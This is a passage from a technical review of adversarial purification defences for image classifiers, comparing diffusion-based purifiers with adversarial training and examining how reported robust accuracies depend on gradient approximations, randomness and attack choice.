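TTC was the most robust on average and kept far more clean accuracy than adversarial training, but some of its losses were large. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. Xing and colleagues advise using no more than three steps when the defender doesn't know how strong the attack will be. Averaging the predictions for nine flipped and cropped versions of each picture, which requires no optimisation, came fairly close to TTC at the smaller budget, though its results varied a lot between runs.

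TTC also improves robust accuracy less when the CLIP model is already robust. It raised PMG-AFT's robust accuracy at 1/255 from 28.8% to 30.8%. Xing and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes the embedding much less sensitive to small changes, so the counterattack can't move it as far.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could circumvent TTC by approximating the counterattack with a single gradient step and running PGD through it, but they give no results for this attack. Given what happened to the anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense, the robust accuracies in the table are best read as scores against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

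Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extend the idea to several versions of each picture. Their method, MAC, makes random copies with changes of position, colour and sharpness, and runs a counterattack on each one. It replaces the yes-or-no check with a weight $w_i$ for each copy $v_i$:

$$d_i=\frac{\|e(T_i(v_i))-e(v_i)\|_2}{\|e(v_i)\|_2},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-a)/b}} .$$

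Here $T_i$ is another random alteration, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that set where and how sharply the weight rises. MAC multiplies each counterattack by its weight, then averages CLIP's similarity scores over all the copies.

MAC uses instability in the opposite way to TTC. It strengthens the counterattack when the embedding moves a lot, whereas TTC triggers the counterattack when the embedding moves only a little. Both can be right because they alter the image differently. TTC adds weak pixel noise, while MAC makes larger changes such as shifts and blurring. Kim and Um found that the movement caused by these larger changes grew steadily with the strength of the attack.

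On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the accuracies in per cent were:

| | Clean | One-step PGD, budget 1 | 100-step PGD, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 90.5 | 78.8 | 26.3 |
| MAC | 90.9 | 82.0 | 80.6 |

MAC barely lost accuracy when the attack became much stronger. As Kim and Um formulate it, the attack maximises CLIP's own loss and leaves out the counterattack, so the attacker is again unaware of the defence. Such an attack is tuned to one exact picture, so random shifts and blurring may disrupt it however strong it is. An informed attacker could average the gradient over many random alterations, as Croce and colleagues did against ADP, to look for a change that survives them.

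## How far can a purifier's reported accuracy be trusted?

An attack that misses the worst case makes a purifier look more robust than it is, as happened with HGD. Newer purifiers are harder to test because many of them run a network dozens of times on each picture and add random noise. Published robust accuracies for one of them, DiffPure, range from 18% to 89% on CIFAR-10, and these figures may all be correct but measure different things.

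Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, and most recent disputes concern it or its relatives. It relies on a diffusion model that learned to generate clean pictures and never saw an attack in training. DiffPure first mixes the incoming picture $x$ with random noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, summarise the reasoning behind the method. The more noise DiffPure adds, the more alike noisy attacked pictures and noisy clean ones become, so the denoised results should be alike too. Too much noise destroys the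 content of the picture, and too little leaves the attack in place.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

PGD works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil this gradient. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. A random defence, such as DiffPure, has a different gradient each time it runs. In a very long computation, which DiffPure also involves, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

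Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that these defences were robust against fully informed attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the nine appeared robust because of spoiled gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

One of the new techniques was BPDA, which Croce and colleagues later used as well. A purifier's output usually looks much like its input, so the attacker runs the real purifier $g$ but computes the gradient as if it had copied the picture:

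$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

This works well against JPEG compression, which rounds numbers and so has a true gradient of zero almost everywhere.

BPDA fails when the purifier responds to small changes very differently from a function that copies its input. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 2 for each unit added to the first of two purified pixels and by 1 for each unit added to the second. BPDA then raises both input pixels by the full budget $\epsilon$. If the purifier shrinks equal changes to the two pixels to a tenth of their size, this increases the loss by only $2\times0.1\epsilon+1\times0.1\epsilon=0.3\epsilon$. If it also doubles equal and opposite changes, raising the first pixel and lowering the second would increase the loss by $2\times2\epsilon-1\times2\epsilon=2\epsilon$, almost seven times as much. High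 accuracy under BPDA can therefore mean that the purifier is robust or that the approximation was poor.

### What better gradients did to the scores

Attackers used BPDA on diffusion purifiers mainly to save memory, because computing the exact gradient the ordinary way means storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

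Lee and Kim gave the attacker a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and computed the gradient through that. The attack still had to fool the real purifier. They tested DiffPure, two related purifiers called GDMP and ADP, and DISCO, which doesn't use a diffusion model. For each purifier, the table compares accuracy under BPDA with the lowest accuracy that PGD or AutoAttack reached using gradients through the purifier. All figures are in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

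| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

DiffPure scored 74.4% with the adjoint method, which therefore also missed much of the damage. ADP's result is almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found with their own attack.

The shortened purifier is still an approximation, but Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients. Their program stores only the picture after each step and recalculates everything else while computing the gradient, which takes about twice as long but keeps memory use constant. DiffPure's accuracy was between 42% and 46%, depending on the details of the test, compared with 80% to 86% under BPDA. Lee and Kim's attack, which takes less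 computation, had therefore come close to the exact result. The difference between BPDA and the exact attack was even larger for a purifier that takes 1,500 random steps guided by an energy function, a learned score of how unusual a picture looks. Its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact attack.

Even an attack that uses exact gradients can overstate a purifier's accuracy if it stops too early. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports an accuracy of 56.0% for DiffPure after 20 rounds of PGD with exact gradients, and 48.9% after 200 rounds that also averaged over more random draws.

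Weaker tests remain in use because the stronger ones require so much computation. The longer of these attacks took about seven days on eight graphics cards to cover 1,024 ImageNet-sized photographs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which purifies sound recordings, still used BPDA in October 2026 because computing gradients through the diffusion process was too demanding.

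### Attackers who must guess the noise, and attackers who know it

DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so a change that fools it once may fail the next time. The standard answer is EOT, the averaging that Croce and colleagues used against ADP. Write $g_r$ for the purifier when its random draw is $r$. The attacker looks for the change with the highest average loss,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_r\big[\ell\big(f(g_r(x+\delta)),y\big)\big],$$

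and estimates its gradient from several runs. In the 20-round attack on DiffPure, averaging over ten draws instead of using a single one lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 56.0%.

An attacker who knows the draw in advance has an easier task, because each draw can have its own attack:

$$\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(g_r(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_r\big[\ell\big(f(g_r(x+\delta)),y\big)\big].$$

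Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely random draws, and a different change to the input fools each one. An attacker who must choose one change without knowing the draw succeeds one time in ten, so robust accuracy is 90%, but it falls to 0% if the attacker knows the draw.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measures both quantities for two purifiers built on DiffPure's recipe. The one called DDPM adds noise at the start and a little more at every denoising step. The one called DDIM adds noise only at the start. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, list the exact result for DDIM with known noise, 4.98%, and credit it to the earlier study. The accuracies, in per cent, are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

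| What the attacker knows about the noise | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| Only its distribution (averages over ten draws) | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4 | 5.0 |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.3 | none added |
| All of it | 16.8 | 5.0 |

According to the earlier study, these purifiers mostly evade attacks instead of removing them. DDIM adds a lot of noise to the picture and then denoises it, but it gives almost no protection once the attacker can plan around that noise. This shows that the denoising network offers little protection of its own. It doesn't quite refute the idea that noise drowns out the attack, because noise can only do that if the attacker chose the attack without knowing the noise.

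If a defender can keep the noise secret, 42.2% is a better estimate of DDIM's accuracy than 4.98%, although a longer attack with more averaging lowered accuracy further, to 36.2%. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh random noise secret, and Hoang and colleagues concede that an attacker who fully knows the noise may be less realistic. Such an attacker would need to predict the output of the program's random number generator, for example by learning its seed.

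Adversarial fine-tuning raised DDIM's accuracy from 5.0% to 39.2% when the attacker knew the noise, but only from 42.2% to 46.5% when the attacker had to average over it. The fine-tuned network had apparently learned to remove attacks, and a test with averaging alone would have missed most of the improvement. But fine-tuning doesn't reliably help. Hoang and colleagues report that DDPM's accuracy with known noise rose only from 16.8% to 17.1%.

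### A purifier with nothing random to discover

PurSAMERE, the purifier that Hoang and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by fixing its noise in advance and letting the attacker know it. It searches near the incoming picture for one that a denoiser can reconstruct well. With $D_\sigma$ for a denoiser that removes noise of strength $\sigma$, the quantity it tries to lower is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[\|x'-D_\sigma(x'+\sigma\eta)\|_2^2\big].$$

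Pictures typical of the training data tend to have a low error. The search takes 232 steps with steadily weaker noise, and is biased toward pictures whose slight variations also have a low error. The classifier trains on both purified and ordinary pictures.

In its most robust setting, PurSAMERE scored 85.7% on clean pictures and 69.1% under attack at 8/255. Hoang and colleagues conclude that it is substantially more robust than the fine-tuned DDIM, whose 39.2% is the best earlier result they list for an attacker who knows the noise. But they attacked PurSAMERE only with BPDA, while the earlier study attacked DDIM with exact gradients. BPDA also assumes that the purifier copies its input, which is a poor match for a search of 232 steps. In this setting, the search may move the picture by a Euclidean distance of 3, well beyond the attacker's limit of 1.74.

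Hoang and colleagues also ran 200 rounds of BPDA instead of 20, on a smaller set of pictures, and accuracy was 67.9%. But extra rounds don't help much if the gradient points the wrong way. They used BPDA because the repeated optimisation makes PurSAMERE hard to differentiate, but Du and colleagues later computed gradients through a purifier with far more steps. Until somebody runs a similar attack on PurSAMERE, 69.1% is only an upper limit on its accuracy, even though removing the randomness makes the attacker's problem simpler to state.

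### One try or ten

FlowPure, the purifier that Collaert and colleagues proposed in 2025, learns how to move an attacked picture towards its clean version. For a pair of pictures $x_0$ (attacked) and $x_1$ (clean), its network $v$ looks at a blend of the two and predicts the direction from one to the other:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|_2^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1 .$$

In use, FlowPure repeatedly moves the incoming picture a little in the predicted direction. One version has no randomness and trains on PGD attacks against the classifier alone, much like the first purifiers. Another trains on random noise instead of attacks and adds noise in use, as DiffPure does.

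Collaert and colleagues compared both versions with DiffPure, GDMP, ADBM and LM, which moves a picture towards ones that a diffusion model considers more likely. Besides BPDA they used DiffHammer, an attack that computes gradients through a shortened purifier and concentrates on the random draws where the purifier is vulnerable. They submitted each attacked picture ten times. The last column counts a picture only if the system was right all ten times. The accuracies are in per cent, for CIFAR-10:

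| Purifier | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.0 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| GDMP | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.2 | 33.8 | 14.9 |
| LM | 82.9 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 32.4 | 13.2 |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0 | 92.2 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FlowPure, random | 89.6 | 88.8 | 74.0 | 43.1 | 21.9 |

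Every purifier did far worse against an informed attacker than against one unaware of the purifier. The version of FlowPure trained on PGD ranked best of the six against the unaware attacker but worst against DiffHammer, an informed attack, so rankings from the easier test can reverse in the harder one. On CIFAR-100, no purifier averaged more than 16.1% accuracy under DiffHammer. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of these purifiers, including their own, is practical against an attacker with full access to gradients.

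Requiring a correct answer on all ten tries is fair if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, but part of the resulting drop in accuracy occurs even without an attack. DiffPure classified clean pictures correctly 90.0% of the time on average, but it classified only 73.7% of them correctly all ten times. An attacker who can keep trying also benefits from this inconsistency.

A defender can reduce the inconsistency by purifying each picture many times and combining the results. Du and colleagues found that this strengthens whichever answer is already more common. With 50 purifications instead of one, DiffPure's clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, and its accuracy under BPDA, a weaker attack, rose from 80.4% to 86.1%. Under the stronger, exact-gradient version of the attack, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 42.8%, because the classifier got most purified copies of most pictures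 wrong.

### AutoAttack and random defences

AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, but it is poorly suited to random purifiers. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with averaging, and ADP's at 59.5% and 33.5%. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, so it should normally reduce accuracy at least as much as plain PGD.

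Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, blame obfuscated gradients and use PGD with averaging to test diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found another cause in AutoAttack's code for random defences, which accepts a change as successful as soon as the system gets the picture wrong once. Suppose the system classifies an attacked picture correctly nine times out of ten. If AutoAttack checks it 20 times, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If it sees one, it keeps this weak attack, which will usually fail in the final test.

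The study changed the program to check each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, and DDPM's from 57.8% to 46.9%, close to the results of PGD with averaging. Chance can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Du and colleagues warn that this happens when researchers count the first mistake as a success without testing the picture again.

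The choice between PGD and AutoAttack can change which defence appears more accurate. The diffusion purifier in *NADD* (2026) is less accurate than adversarially trained classifiers under PGD but more accurate under AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack tends to overstate the accuracy of random purifiers, the PGD result is more informative.

### How the attacker prepared

Attackers who don't know the defence can still differ in how well prepared they are. One experiment in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, used JPEG compression to defend an AI agent that answered questions about 126 photographs containing text. The attack budget was 8/255, and the first set of attacks included changes designed to survive JPEG at quality settings from 60 to 95, where a lower number means heavier compression.

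Against these attacks, compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9%. When the researchers added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%, so heavy compression had looked more robust partly because the first attacks weren't prepared for it. At quality 50, close to the range of the first attacks, the extra attack lowered accuracy only from 47.9% to 47.1%.

Diffusion purifiers also did worse when the attacker knew about them. On 60 web-shop pages, with a much larger perturbation budget of 64/255, one purifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. A version that adds more noise to part of the page fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. The researchers treat the scores against the informed attacker as upper limits. Their attack averaged over only two random draws per round, so a more thorough attack might lower both scores.

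Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks made against one purifier often work against others.

### Checking a claimed result

These questions help in reading a reported robust accuracy:

1. Did the attack target the purifier and the classifier together? If it targeted only the classifier, the score applies only while attackers don't know about the purifier.
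2. How did the attacker get the gradient? A score from BPDA alone is a loose upper limit, especially for a purifier that takes many steps.
3. If the defence is random, how many draws did the attacker average over, and did the score keep falling with more draws or more rounds?
4. Does the score count one purification per picture, a vote over many, or the worst of several tries? Did the attacker know the noise?
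5. Does the attack behave sensibly? A larger budget should lower accuracy, an unlimited one should bring it to zero, and many small steps should do more damage than one big step.
6. Did the attacker prepare for the settings that the defence really uses, such as its compression quality or noise level?
7. How many pictures did the test include? With about 500, a score near 45% has a margin of error of roughly four points. In three runs by Du and colleagues on the same 60 pictures, with one purification each, DiffPure's score ranged from 48% to 58%.

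## How do purifiers compare with adversarially trained classifiers?

A fair comparison needs the same test images, perturbation budget and classifier architecture for both defences. It also needs an attack that works on both, which is harder to arrange because AutoAttack tends to overstate the accuracy of randomised purifiers. PGD with gradients averaged over several runs suits them better.

The table below shows results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. WRN-28 and WRN-70 are smaller and larger versions of the WideResNet classifier design. The figures for DiffPure and the 2021 classifiers come from *NADD*, and those for AMRM-Pure come from Dou and colleagues. The figures for the 2023 classifier and CARSO, a defence built on top of it, come from *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi, 2023).

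| Defence | Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Attacker knew the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 | WRN-28 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 | Yes |
| Adversarial training, 2021 | WRN-70 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 66.6 | Yes |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | WRN-28 | 92.2 | – | 67.7 | Yes |
| DiffPure | WRN-28 | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.1 | Yes |
| NADD | WRN-28 | 90.2 | 59.5 | 71.1 | Yes |
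| NADD | WRN-70 | 90.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | Yes |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | WRN-28 | 93.1 | 62.1 | 75.8 | Yes |
| CARSO | WRN-28 | 86.9 | 76.9 | 76.1 | Yes |
| RTFE | ResNet-18 | 75.9 | 49.9 | – | Yes |
| MAEP | – | 92.3 | – | 88.7 | No |

The last two rows have no comparable adversarially trained classifier. The RTFE protects a different classifier design, and the attack on MAEP did not account for the purifier. The table omits PurSAMERE because its score comes only from BPDA, and it omits A5 because the defender acts before the attacker.

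Some adversarially trained classifiers are more robust than those in the table. Ballarin and colleagues cite a record, at the time they wrote, of 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, set by a network about three times as large as theirs. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 73.7%, with 93.7% on clean pictures. Rows with the same classifier design give a better comparison of the methods, while the records show what a defender with a large computing budget can achieve.

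### NADD's split result

NADD (noise-amplified diffusion defence) adds far more noise than other diffusion purifiers. In one example, an ordinary diffusion purifier given that much noise could no longer restore a panda's recognisable shape.

NADD recovers the content by mixing the incoming picture back in while it removes the noise. Write $x$ for the incoming picture, $\tilde x_i$ for what the diffusion model alone would produce at step $i$, and $u$ for a random change. The update then amounts to

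$$\hat x_i=(1-w_i)\,\tilde x_i+w_i\,(x+u),$$

where the weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise level falls.

The input image $x$ may contain the attack, so NADD keeps the length of $u$ between a minimum and a maximum, which places the target in a ring around $x$. A target too close to $x$ would bring the attack back, and one too far away might belong to another class. NADD also stops the mixing before the noise is gone and leaves the last steps to the diffusion model. When the mixing continued to the end, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

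With the smaller classifier, NADD is 7.7 points ahead of adversarial training from 2021 under AutoAttack but 6.5 points behind it under PGD. With the larger classifier, it is 4.4 points ahead under AutoAttack and 10.0 points behind under PGD.

The adversarially trained classifiers score about three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, as expected. NADD scores more than ten points higher under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack must be missing many changes that PGD finds. NADD's higher score under AutoAttack therefore doesn't make up for its lower score under PGD.

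Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so each defence is best judged by its lowest score. By that measure, NADD scores 59.5% against 63.4% for adversarial training with the smaller classifier, and 60.0% against 66.6% with the larger one. NADD's figures come from 512 images and have a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller gap could be chance. Even so, NADD's lead under AutoAttack is not evidence that it is more robust, because a single attack can greatly overstate robustness. The same purifier scored 85.2% under BPDA, well above its lowest score.

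*NADD* conjectures that extra noise helps by deceiving attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, NADD might do much worse against an attacker who knew the random draws, as the purifier DDIM did. The paper does not test this.

### AMRM-Pure

AMRM-Pure uses a trained network that divides a picture into patches, hides some, and predicts them from the visible ones. It uses *attention*, a mechanism that calculates how much each visible patch should contribute to each prediction.

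Dou and colleagues found that attacks disturb these contributions. In one photograph, the network had to fill in a hole in a roll of tape. With the clean picture, it drew mostly on nearby patches and on another hole of the same kind. With the attacked picture, it drew on distant patches that looked nothing like the hole, and its reconstructions of attacked pictures were worse. The reconstruction error can therefore serve as a sign of an attack, and AMRM-Pure changes the picture to lower it:

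1. Hide some patches and let the network fill them in.
2. Measure the squared difference between the network's version of those patches and the incoming one.
3. Move every brightness value by a fixed step $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers this error.
4. Pull back any change that exceeds the defender's limit $\eta$, and repeat.

With $L_{\text{rec}}$ for the reconstruction error, one round reads

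$$x^{s}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1}),\,\eta\big).$$

This method is PGD with a different objective, and like SOAP it needs no label. The fine-tuned version adds a training stage in which Dou and colleagues attack the purifier and classifier together, then train the purifier so that the classifier classifies the attacked pictures correctly.

The best version of AMRM-Pure uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from hidden patches. To test how much of the robustness comes from their procedure, Dou and colleagues also used the same model the way DiffPure does, adding noise and then removing it. Robust accuracy under PGD was 43.0% with DiffPure's method and 50.6% with AMRM-Pure. With the fine-tuned model, it was 47.6% and 62.1%, respectively. The procedure therefore helps, at least against this attack.

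Dou and colleagues compare purifiers with each other under PGD, but they compare their own with adversarial training only under AutoAttack. The table puts both of the purifier's scores beside the most robust adversarially trained classifier in their comparison. All the systems use WRN-28 and the budget is 8/255:

| | AMRM-Pure, clean | AMRM-Pure, PGD | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
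|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 35.7 |
| SVHN | 95.4 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 95.2 | 61.9 |

Under AutoAttack, the purifier scores higher than the adversarially trained classifiers on all three datasets. By its lowest score, it is about level with them on CIFAR-10 and roughly six points behind on the other two. On CIFAR-10 it is also 5.6 points behind the 2023 classifier used for CARSO, which has the same design and almost the same clean accuracy.

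Dou and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained classifiers used a million extra training pictures, while their purifier used none. This difference is smaller than it sounds because, as they also note, researchers often generate such pictures with a diffusion model. Adversarial training can therefore benefit from a diffusion model during training, while the purifier has to run one on every picture.

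The 62.1% may also somewhat overstate the purifier's performance, because it is the best of four results. The fine-tuned purifier scored 49.2% with 15 time steps, 51.3% with 20, 62.1% with 25 and 58.2% with 30. For attacks limited to a Euclidean length of 1, the paper gives 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5% in different places for what appears to be the same purifier, classifier and attack.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet at 4/255, the results in per cent are:

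| Defence | Clean | Attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, most robust in *NADD* | 63.9 | AutoAttack | 39.1 |
| Adversarial training, most accurate in *NADD* | 67.4 | AutoAttack | 35.5 |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | 71.5 | AutoAttack | 38.7 |
| NADD, ResNet-50 | 76.2 | AutoAttack | 44.2 |
| DiffPure, ResNet-101 | 77.5 | PGD | 30.2 |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned, ResNet-101 | 79.5 | PGD | 36.9 |

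In all these tests the attacker knew the whole system. *NADD* calls its 44.2% a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the only adversarially trained classifiers in its comparison are older ones. It also gives no PGD result for ImageNet. If PGD lowered NADD's score there by as much as it does on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy would be about 33%, below the 39.1% for adversarial training. That is a guess, but it has some support from DiffPure, which scores 8.5 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, although the PGD test used the larger classifier.

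AMRM-Pure's ImageNet results can't be compared directly with those for adversarial training because the classifiers differ. But the gap in clean accuracy is large enough to matter, with NADD nine points ahead of the most accurate adversarially trained classifier in its comparison.

### The case for each defence

On CIFAR-10, purifiers have lost most of their advantage in accuracy on clean pictures. AMRM-Pure lowers the undefended classifier's score from 96.8% to 93.1%, while the 2023 adversarially trained classifier scores 92.2%. The larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues scores slightly higher than AMRM-Pure. The purifiers' advantage still looks substantial on ImageNet, where adversarial training reduces accuracy more, though a comparison with newer classifiers might shrink it.

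A purifier also doesn't change the classifier's weights, and some purifiers work with classifiers other than the one they were trained with. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned AMRM-Pure with WRN-28, which gave a robust accuracy of 62.1% under PGD. Robust accuracy was 58.4% when they used the same purifier with WRN-70 and 54.2% with ResNet-50. The RTFE lost much more robust accuracy when used with a different classifier. NADD doesn't need training for a particular classifier because it uses ready-made diffusion models.

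Adversarial training has a known weakness against attacks that the classifier wasn't trained on. The purifier AToP withstood attacks that shift pixels far better than an adversarially trained classifier did. AMRM-Pure was fine-tuned on attacks that limit the change to each brightness value, and it scored 65.1% against attacks that limit only the sum of all the changes. That test didn't include an adversarially trained classifier for comparison.

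NADD provides the best matched evidence for purifiers in any of these comparisons. Against attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, its lowest score with WRN-28 is 81.0%, compared with 78.8% for the best classifier trained specifically for such attacks. With WRN-70, the two are nearly level, at 82.2% and 82.3%.

*NADD* concludes that purifiers don't depend on the kind of attack, but it reports different best settings for different attacks, and a defender has to choose the settings before knowing which attack will come. The mixing should stop at a noise level of 0.585 for attacks limited in how much they change each brightness value, and at 0.434 for attacks limited in the Euclidean size of the whole change. The purifier's clean accuracy also differs between the two tests, at 90.2% and 93.3%, so the tests don't appear to use one fixed system.

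Adversarially trained classifiers are much easier to test because they give the same answer every time and the gradient passes through only one network. Their owners therefore have a better idea of how robust they are, although being easy to test doesn't make them more robust. PGD and AutoAttack scores differ by at most four points for the 2021 classifiers in the first table, but by 11 to 16 points for diffusion purifiers. Ballarin and colleagues quote a similar difference for AToP, which scored 78.1% under AutoAttack and 66.4% under PGD.

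### The cost of purifying every picture

Most of the computation for adversarial training happens before the classifier goes into use. After that, the classifier takes no longer per picture than an ordinary one of the same design. A purifier, however, adds processing time for every picture, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

*NADD* measured the time to purify one ImageNet picture on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. DiffPure took 4.1 seconds. Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the diffusion process, took 47.0 seconds with eight runs. The NADD purifier took 1.1 seconds because it uses a newer kind of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. Even at that speed, purifying a million pictures would take one processor twelve and a half days.

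AMRM-Pure doesn't use noticeably less computation than DiffPure. On a less powerful processor, with batches of 32 ImageNet pictures, Dou and colleagues measured 62.5 seconds for the best version of AMRM-Pure and 81.5 for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, AMRM-Pure was slower, taking 29.7 seconds compared with 12.4 for DiffPure. A faster version of AMRM-Pure took 11.8 seconds, but its robust accuracy was only 45.2%.

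Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, argue that diffusion purifiers need too much computation for a company handling millions of pictures a day. They rate simple processing such as JPEG compression as needing little computation, small purifying networks a moderate amount, and diffusion models a lot. They also object to the amount of computation that adversarial training requires.

Their own purifier is for attackers who can only send pictures to a system and read its output. Such an attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the outputs for two nearly identical pictures. Write $F$ for the output the attacker wants to lower, $v$ for a random direction and $\mu$ for a small step. If the system uses purifier $g_1$ for one query and $g_2$ for the other, the estimate is

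$$\frac{F(g_1(x+\mu v))-F(g_2(x))}{\mu}\,v .$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.01 and the step changes the output by 0.002. With the same purifier both times, the difference in output divided by $\mu$ is 0.2. If switching purifiers adds 0.05 to the difference, the fraction becomes 5.2, mostly because of the switch. With a single small purifier of this type and no randomness, robust accuracy on ImageNet was only 5.1% under a strong attack.

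Guo and colleagues split each picture into patches and assign a randomly chosen purifier to each patch. This takes the same total computation as using one purifier, whereas running several purifiers on every picture would multiply it. The method slows attackers down, but they can still make progress with enough queries because their estimate is correct on average for the mixture of purifiers.

### CARSO combines both defences

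A purifier placed in front of a robust classifier can make it less robust, as HGD and APE-GAN did, and JATP at best left it about as robust as before. CARSO connects the two networks differently:

1. An adversarially trained classifier processes the incoming picture. The system keeps the signals from its inner layers and ignores its answer.
2. A generative network receives these signals and some random numbers, and draws a possible clean version of the picture. It never receives the picture itself.
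3. The network repeats this with new random numbers until there are eight versions.
4. The same classifier scores all eight, and a formula combines the scores into one answer.

Ballarin and colleagues reason that an attack grows as it passes through the layers, so the inner signals may reveal more about it than the pixels do. They train the generative network on clean pictures and on FGSM and PGD attacks at half and full budget. These attacks target the classifier alone, as they did for the first purifiers, but the final tests attack the whole system. At 8/255, the accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack were:

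| | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Attacked, classifier alone | Attacked, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9 | 68.1 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.2 | 56.3 | 31.3 | 53.6 |

CARSO lowers clean accuracy by five to nine points beyond the loss from adversarial training. Ballarin and colleagues attribute part of this additional loss to their generative network, a variational autoencoder, which generates complex images poorly. They chose it to make the tests fair, since exact gradients pass through it easily.

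The gains are large, and CARSO doesn't show the reversal seen with diffusion purifiers, since its score under AutoAttack is slightly below its score under PGD. But the results on the harder datasets look too good. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by 34.7 points when it is used alone but lowers CARSO's by only 1.4, even though CARSO depends on the internal signals of that same classifier, which the attacker can clearly disturb.

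The formula that combines the scores may be part of the reason. Write $s_{ik}$ for the score of class $i$ on version $k$. The final probability of class $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{s_{ik}}\Big),$$

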